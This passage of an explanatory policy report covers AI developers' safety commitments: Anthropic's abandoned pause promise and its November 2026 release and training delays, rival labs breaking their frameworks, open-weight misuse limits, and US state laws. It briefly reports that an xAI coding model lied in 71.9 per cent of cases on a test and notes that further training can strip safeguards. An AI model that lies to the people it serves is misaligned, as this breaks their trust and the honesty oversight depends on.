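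Recruiting gives companies another reason to adopt safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get hired. Rivals might then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Pressure from recruits also works only for safeguards they know and care about.

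Legal risk also gives companies a reason to use filters. American courts judging negligence often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company that leaves out a filter is harder to defend when a rival has shown that one adds only 1 per cent to computing costs. Amodei wants to keep this pressure, and argues that complying with a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm its carelessness causes.

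Governments have mostly asked AI companies for promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the main American AI companies told world leaders that they would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and follow their own safety frameworks. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for such frameworks.

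### Models that anyone can download

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out a misuse filter as easily as a watermark. But the developer can still limit what the model learns during training.

Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test. It published the weights on 4 November.

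Security firms use hacking skills to find weaknesses before criminals do, so Moonshot gave up something that customers value. The new model may still be better at hacking than its predecessor, because better programming skills help with hacking too. Users can also train a published model further, which Anthropic's ASL-3 standard describes as a likely way to remove safeguards. Removing data makes misuse harder, but the developer cannot block a user or correct a mistake after publishing the model.

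### The pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy went beyond particular safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when ASL-3 began, described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its protections fell behind its models.

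Anthropic's commitment was never absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. It remained committed to the ASL-3 filters and security whatever its rivals did. Stronger measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would try to promote but could not promise to follow alone.

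Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. When a test result can halt a company's main product, the people interpreting it have a reason to find the model harmless. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

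The safeguards that survived were the ones Anthropic had already built. Surprisingly, the change weakened its plans for theft protection more clearly than its plans for filters. Protection against theft by states, which is Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, became only a recommendation for the industry. A company with an asset to guard evidently will not always pay for every level of protection.

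Khlaaf called the change a "strategic announcement" that Anthropic was open for business. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that with the change Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

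Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, also disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They reason that if Anthropic kept the promise, it would either honour it and fall behind, or use the footnote and have an incentive to understate the extra risk. They prefer an open admission of the problem, combined with the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced alongside the change. They still worry that Anthropic largely judges its own work and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added openness.

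Other companies have also appeared to break their own rules. Gallagher reports that xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding tool. In February 2026 OpenAI released a model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity without all the safeguards its framework appeared to require. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, but two outside critics disputed this.

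### The delays of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had chosen to hold back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how far two of its measures would postpone dangerous AI:

| Measure | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models | Postponed some launches |
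| Delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values) | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Trial of a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | A first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself | Full automation of AI research arrives about two weeks later, if the wait continues |

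The release pause is the best evidence here that a company will give up sales for better misuse filters. Anthropic could presumably have sold the new models, and a better filter mostly protects people who are not its customers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company had finished an automated system for testing its biological-weapons filters, meant to match the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme for finding weaknesses. Tougher tests like this can make an existing filter look less adequate. But Anthropic both set the standard for release and judged that its filters had missed it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause cost or when the filters will be good enough.

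The training delay, by contrast, was mainly for theft protection and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no security incident had caused it. Lifland's estimate is much smaller because research continued during the delay. It comes from a model with wide uncertainty, and he thinks it is slightly too low. He considers the announcement a step in the right direction but would prefer a much longer halt and an international agreement.

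A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Dearnaley pointed to other sacrifices that would be harder to fake, such as moving researchers from building models to safety work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, on top of dozens who had already moved.

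Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This counts against the idea that investors always punish caution. However, Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors may have been reacting to those instead.

The delays don't restore the old commitment, which outsiders could hold Anthropic to. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It can also resume when it likes.

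### What state laws require

Three American states have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law:

| Law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
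| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. None of the duties in the table requires a misuse filter. If a company's published framework promises one, dropping the filter without changing the framework could break the law, but a company can avoid this by promising less in the framework.

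Gallagher argues that Anthropic has done so. Shortly before the California law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. It defines levels of risk but, in her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed its legal framework without establishing that its filters were adequate. She suggests that independent experts should write the standards, as they do for company accounts in the United States. She also reports Dean Ball's view that it helps to leave the details open, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the best safeguards.

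The penalties add little pressure. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is the same for a first violation. The company in the earlier example would spend $100 million a year to run a filter, so one maximum fine would cost it about as much as four days of filtering.
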